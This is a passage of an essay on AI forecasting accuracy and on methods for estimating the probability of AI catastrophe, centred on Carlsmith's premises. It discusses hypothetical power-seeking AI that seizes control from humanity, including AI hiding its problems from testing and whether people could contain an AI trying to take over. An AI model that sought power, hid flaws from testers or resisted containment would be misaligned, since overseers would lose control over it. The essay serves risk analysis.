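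In the tournament's climate questions, both groups underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. This helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

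People who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year, and 421 people took part. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
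| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it.

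The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the companies had already reached about $6.4 billion by December. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they had been well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical weapons risk from medium to high during the year, and it did.

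Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts over the following year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AIscores reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

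A forecast for December 2026 is clearly too low once AI has beaten it, but nobody can show that one was too high until December is over. A review in October will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may still turn out to be too high. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, because AI nearly reached his 2030 figure more than three years early.

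The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A median of 2054 allows for some probability on early dates, but the researchers can't have thought a solution by 2026 was likely. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

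Forecasters have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress, but not always. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had got the overall pace "just right". But an earlier review for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

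One reason for the recent misses is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, did much the same in January 2026. Her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

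### How AI 2027 has held up

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to grade because it contains many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, had raised this to about 75% by July. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%.

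The single percentage covers very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. The estimated speedup of AI research was also behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had come to think they had set its starting value too high.

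The grade for coding time horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. The overall average is about 65% across categories and 75% across individual predictions, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think the second figure is a worse indicator.

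The scenario's takeoff ran from the start to the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both ranges assume a constant pace, but the pace had apparently changed by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

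The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet. The 65% result is better than it sounds, because their median dates were later than the scenario's and they therefore expected events to run somewhat behind it.

### Predictions that were too fast

Company heads and other famous people have a worse record when they name a year. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI and uses AI models to check verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's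 that AI would soon write 90% of code, OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists.

The score of one out of five mostly agrees with Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, although it looks much worse. Todd found that what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Marking each claim right or wrong by its deadline counts a six-month delay as a complete miss. Choosing attention-grabbing predictions also favours extreme ones. Hinton claimed that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but the website graded him on whether radiologists lost their jobs. They didn't, and their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

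A more serious criticism is that forecasters have been predicting the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured for its real work and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the curve in *AI 2027* is more than 110 times too high.

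Ratios this large partly reflect how demanding the 80% standard is. If a fifth of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or a request that makes no sense, AI can't exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks, and the horizon falls to almost nothing. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum, and his main point still seems right. Most LEAP panellists expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Their forecast was too slow for METR's tasks, but it would have been much too optimistic for ordinary office work.

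Forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on the wider economy so soon. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. So far there have been no large effects on GDP or employment. This was in one sense an easy forecast, since it amounted to predicting no change. It is compatible with the revenue surprise, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of American GDP.

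### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have their own forecasting track records. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its paid professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters that summer were all professionals. Using more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together trailed by 12 points.

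In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a company that builds forecasting bots. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match, so it doesn't prove that the bots are as good as people. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that the best AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark.

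These contests use questions about things like elections, which are settled within months. The results are a reason to take bots' short-term forecasts seriously, but they give little support to the 10% risk of catastrophe that Julian Kauk got from language models.

### Accuracy and estimates of catastrophe

There would be some reason to believe the higher risk estimates if the people who gave them were also more accurate about AI's abilities, and comparing groups suggests they were. In the Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and the experts did better on all four AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who trusts such estimates at all should prefer those of the forecasting specialists.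 The AI questions that have resolved since then favor the AI experts instead.

Comparing individual participants doesn't support either side. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. That test covers all 38 questions, including ones on hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so it could easily miss a real relationship between risk estimates and accuracy on AI questions alone. But there are only four AI questions, and their outcomes share a cause, so they can't be used to rank 169 people by accuracy.

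The survey for 2025 is also inconclusive. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI also notes that three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so there were few sceptics to compare them with.

Even a strong relationship would have limited consequences, because these questions mostly test beliefs about when AI will become powerful, not about what happens afterwards. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction was still only 1%, against the experts' 6%. A superforecaster who now admits to having greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress therefore has a reason to move from about 0.2% towards 1%, but the benchmark results don't show whether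 to go from there to 6%.

The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The outcome will be a better test of timelines than any exam score, but it won't test either group's beliefs about extinction.

### Can a record expose an inflated estimate?

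Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't help assess forecasts of catastrophe, even in principle, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

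In their derivation, ε is G's minimum, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below ε. On those events, F's expected advantage is on the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is on the order of ε² and ε³, respectively. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For that to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the log score or 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

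These figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, as Narayanan and Kapoor specify. Luck then affects their scores separately, even on the many events where they would have given the same forecast, and its effect is much larger than the tiny difference between them. In tournaments, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G get identical scores on every event above 1%, and the luck on those events cancels when their scores are compared.

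The following calculation is the author's own and comes from no source. On shared questions, G's Brier score is worse by ε³/3 per event on average, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is about ε⁴/3. F has a 95% chance of leading once her expected lead is 1.645 times its standard error, which happens at

$$N = 1.645^2\times\frac{\varepsilon^4/3}{(\varepsilon^3/3)^2}\approx\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 80{,}000$$

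Under the log score, the mean and variance of the difference are both about ε²/4, so N is about 11/ε², or 110,000. The normal approximation underestimates N slightly because very few of the rare events occur, and correcting for this adds roughly a quarter to both figures. About 100,000 shared questions are therefore enough under either rule, which is a thousandth of the published figure for the log score and a ten-millionth of the published figure for the Brier score.

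Most of those 100,000 questions are wasted, because F and G agree on 99% of them. If an organiser asks only about events whose true probability is below 1%, about 1,000 questions are enough. Choosing these events takes some judgement, because their true probabilities are unknown, but insurers and engineers deal with many events that are clearly rare.

A gross exaggeration shows up even sooner. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whom to trust if one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at one in a million. If each had given that same probability to 300 other independent events and none had happened, that record would favour the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. Systematic exaggeration of small risks is therefore not "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament of a few hundred to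 a few thousand rare events could detect it, and a bot could answer all the questions in an afternoon.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure of the right number does best to choose from the high end of her range. They specify in a footnote that the best choice is the mean of the range, which can be far above the middle. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say 0.5%. But this estimate isn't biased, because if she is right to be evenly split, such events will happen about once in 200 cases.

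Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about subject matter still holds. There will never be 300 AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, and if one causes extinction, nobody will be left to score them. A tournament would have to use other rare events, such as dam failures, coups and aircraft accidents, and a forecaster could be excellently calibrated on all of them and still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe that prediction. They accept that a good record on some AI milestones is evidence about others, but extinction is much less like anything forecasters have been scored on.

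If a forecaster gives every unlikely event a 1% chance, and her record on 1,000 forecasts about dam failures and coups shows that this is too high, her 1% estimate for AI is probably too high as well, unless she has a specific argument for that number. A good record on rare events shows that a forecaster doesn't have this careless habit, but it can't show that her argument about AI is correct.

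## Estimating catastrophe by multiplying steps

Since a track record can't show that an argument about AI catastrophe is correct, readers have to examine the argument itself. A forecaster can make this easier by splitting the catastrophe into steps that must all happen. She gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, and multiplies them:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n)=P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times\cdots\times P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

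Nobody disputes the formula, which is a basic rule of probability. The dispute is about whether people can supply sensible numbers for it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems are labelled "strategic AI" in the table. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a strategic AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to seize it.

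| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build strategic AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build strategic AI that would, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
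| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for his estimates matter more than the exact figures. He doubts premise 2 a little because collections of specialised systems might do most jobs without any of them planning strategically. On premise 3, he expects perfect safety to be very hard, but thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems unless the AI was hiding them. He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any reach the trillion-dollar scale of premise 4. That much damage equals only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity as a whole losing control.

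Small changes to the probability of each premise can change the product substantially. Adding ten percentage points to every premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points gives less than 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines can't easily explain the whole increase, because his other four numbers would give only 9.9% even if premises 1 and 2 were both certain. He had probably also become more worried about a later step, or about catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

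### Where other people's numbers differ

The report's twelve reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of two reviewers, Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad, and with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
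|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

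The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, one-fiftieth of his 25%. They expected dangerous AI to be possible, tempting to build and hard to make safe, but they also expected people to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from Premise 6, that a future run by AI systems that took power against our wishes would be drastically worse than what humanity could otherwise have had. Whether this is true is largely a question of ethics, and a good record of forecasting elections is little help in answering it. Replacing Carlsmith's 95% for this premise with the superforecasters' 40% lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.2%.

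Thorstad's estimate, roughly one in 4.5 million, depends mostly on his very low probabilities for premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, Thorstad's chain would give 0.7%. Thorstad (2026) makes the philosophical case against the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, including power. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. If he is right, confidence in catastrophe is unjustified. But a thesis can be true even if nobody has successfully defended it, so a probability as low as one in a thousand needs further argument.

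### Do long chains push the answer down?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this estimate as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy while the primaries were still going on. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had by then passed four stages, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while traders on prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

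Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't really imagine the earlier steps having happened when they estimate the chance of a later one. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps that all depend on how hard AI is to control. Each step has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who finds the two cases equally likely would give any one step a 50% chance, and multiplying the four estimates gives about 6%. The correct answer is about 33%. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the conditional probabilities of the four steps are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%.

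A forecaster who has learned to avoid overconfidence may be reluctant to write down those last two numbers. This reluctance is Yudkowsky's second complaint, and the problem gets worse as steps are added. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't reach a total above about 26% with six steps, whatever the evidence.

He also objects that such chains leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this objection. His total covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so he calls it a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other kinds of power-seeking. For example, people could build strategic AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want.

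This can matter a lot. In the table, Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was also higher than the product of their medians for each step, but medians don't necessarily multiply that way.

Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by redoing it with three premises instead of six. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because he already knew the answer he was trying to match.

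In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that catastrophe requires every condition to hold in Carlsmith's model, while any one of several conditions is enough in Soares's. Survival in Soares's model therefore requires several things to all go well. If there are six and each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival is about 26%.

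A long chain of steps lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster puts at the end. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of humanity surviving a century with superintelligence, which requires surviving every year of it. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each year, the chance of surviving all hundred would be 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of extinction.

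Harms was criticising a five-step estimate that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they are able to defeat humanity, which multiply to 2.6%. The blogger, who had read Yudkowsky, replied that he had explicitly assumed the earlier steps when choosing each number. Harms answers that saying so isn't enough. The third number does look too low, because the failure of ordinary training would itself be evidence that the problem is hard. Raising it from 30% to 60% doubles the total. The blogger also gave an 8% chance of catastrophe from deliberate misuse, about three times his figure for the entire chain, so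 2.6% is well below his estimate of the total risk from AI.

### Do good stories push it up?

The bias can also go the other way. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood somewhere in North America. That is impossible, since every flood of the first kind is also one of the second. The earthquake makes the flood easier to picture. The same effect may explain why respondents gave higher answers to AI Impacts' question about loss of control than to its broader one.

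A six-step argument is a detailed story, and a reader who finds it vivid may assign too high a probability to every step. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own argument. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that he discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried.

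Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), defends multiplying the probabilities of steps. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. He concedes that it is hard to imagine earlier steps having happened, but notes that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of customers will get through each stage, and do much better this way than by guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time.

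Thousands of customers go through those stages, however, so a business soon finds out which of its numbers is wrong. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't check their numbers this way, but they can also estimate the overall probability directly, and write out the steps to survival in as much detail as the steps to disaster. If the answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

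### "Dissolving" the risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay written for a prize contest, claims that most people who multiply steps get far too high an answer because they use a single number for each step. Its author surveyed 42 readers of blogs and forums where AI risk is a common topic, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that AGI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

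He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

Low-risk worlds are common because one low probability makes the whole product low. Five steps at 60% and one at 10% give 0.8%, and raising the other five can't bring the product above 10%, since no probability can exceed 100%. The essay is right about this, given its assumptions.

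The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to very small numbers. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%. A decision-maker needs the ordinary mean, because it matches the expected losses. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The ordinary mean is 15.05%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 2%. If a thousand planets faced this risk, half at each level, about 150 would be lost on average, nearly all of them from the 30% group. An insurer who used the 2% figure would have set aside money for only 20.

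An expected-loss calculation therefore uses the mean risk, about 15% here, no matter how many of the worlds are safe. The median can be even more misleading than the geometric mean. If the risk is 0.1% in nine worlds out of ten and 50% in the tenth, the median risk is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%.

The essay borrows its method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. They were right not to rely on the mean number of alien civilisations, because it can be large even when there may well be none. If ten billion civilisations and none are equally likely, the mean is five billion, but seeing no aliens would not be surprising. But when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability of catastrophe, its mean is the overall probability of catastrophe.

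Spreading out the steps cannot reduce that mean either. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which is 9.7% for this survey. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average rather than from anything learned about AI.

The simulations also make the mistake in the four-step example above. Picking each answer from a different person assumes that the steps are unrelated, but someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the results gives about 17% instead of 9.6%, although missing answers may explain some of that. (How to average people who disagree is a separate problem.)

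If the risk could be either tiny or enormous, finding out which is worth a lot of money. This is the essay's best recommendation, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. In the simulations, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts put the chance that people couldn't at 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents.

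### How engineers do it

Nuclear engineers have multiplied conditional probabilities for half a century, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They draw an event tree, which starts with a problem such as a burst pipe and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the pumps, valves and operators that could have caused it. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several parts must all fail, and add them, provided they are small, when any one failure is enough. A fault tree can therefore include the alternative routes that Yudkowsky complains are left out, but only if the engineers think of them.

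Engineers also have a standard way to handle steps that aren't independent. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and two backup pumps each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts, so an accident happens once in ten million years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, the accident becomes about eleven times as likely. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors, and three melted down.

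Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of steps are uncertain even for nuclear reactors, where there are decades of records on pumps and valves. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Three years later, a review for the country's nuclear regulator concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

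Carlsmith's premises have much thinner evidence. The evidence for premise 1 includes measured trends in what AI can do. For premise 2 it includes AI companies' revenues, though these don't show whether the most profitable systems will need to plan strategically. Premise 3 is partly testable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that are easier to investigate, such as whether an AI system knows if it is in training or in use. But people interpret the same behaviour differently. Bentham's Bulldog pointed to today's friendly models as a sign that training works, while Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Premises 4 and 5 concern how society would respond to something it has never faced, and nobody has failure rates for such responses.

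Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply engineers' risk assessment methods to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace paths from each to harm in society, and record the reasoning behind every estimate. This should make them less likely to overlook a path, but it can't supply missing failure rates.

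Misuse of AI for cyberattacks is a more promising subject, because attacks are common and leave records. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each of which breaks a different kind of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage a success does. Expected damage is roughly the product of the four, so if AI raised each by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

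Past incidents provide some evidence about the level of risk before AI. Estimates of how much AI adds to that risk rest mostly on judgment. Barrett, Murray and colleagues asked experts, and language models playing the part of experts, what a given score on a test such as Cybench would mean for real attackers. AI already scores so high on Cybench that the test can barely distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

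## Probabilities for events without precedent

Humanity has never gone extinct, so a forecaster who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction can't base that number on similar past cases, as she could for cyberattacks, which happen often. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that she has only three ways to convince a sceptic: appeal to past cases, deduce the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

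Insurers estimate a person's chance of a car accident from accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. There is never one correct class, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change an insurer's estimate by only 20%. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than Tetlock's examples do.

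Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of much larger ones. Physics, including data from nuclear tests, indicates how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Even so, the published figures differ. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) quotes an annual chance of one in ten million for an extinction-level impact. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) quotes one in a billion for a large impact, though the two figures may refer to asteroids of different sizes.

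The same method works badly for dangers that depend on people. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies it to terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the number of deaths per attack follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the data show the pattern only over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation extends it by another factor of ten million. If the pattern curved downward very slightly, the probability would be a thousand times smaller, and titotal advises against taking the estimate seriously.

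For AI, there isn't even a past pattern to extrapolate. The closest thing to a theory is a model like Cotra's, which compares computers with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in such models much weaker than those used to estimate asteroid risk, and the models don't cover whether people would lose control of AGI after building it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

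Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they claim that nobody can currently justify one for this event. They are right if a justification has to convince every reasonable sceptic. But a precedent too poor to give a probability may still make some estimates look implausible.

### Competing precedents

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected such precedents in what he describes as a rough, non-academic exercise. These are some of his results for the fifty years after superhuman AGI appears:

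| Reference class | Outcome measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a much more capable species | Extinction | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Major inventions | Transformation of society | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |

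People who worry about AI tend to prefer the first row. Many large mammals died out soon after humans reached their continents, and the usual arguments about AI seeking resources concern intelligence in general, so they should also apply to humans among animals. The obvious difference is that people train AI systems and test them before release, which no animal did with humans. Biological causes of extinction may also have no counterpart in AI.

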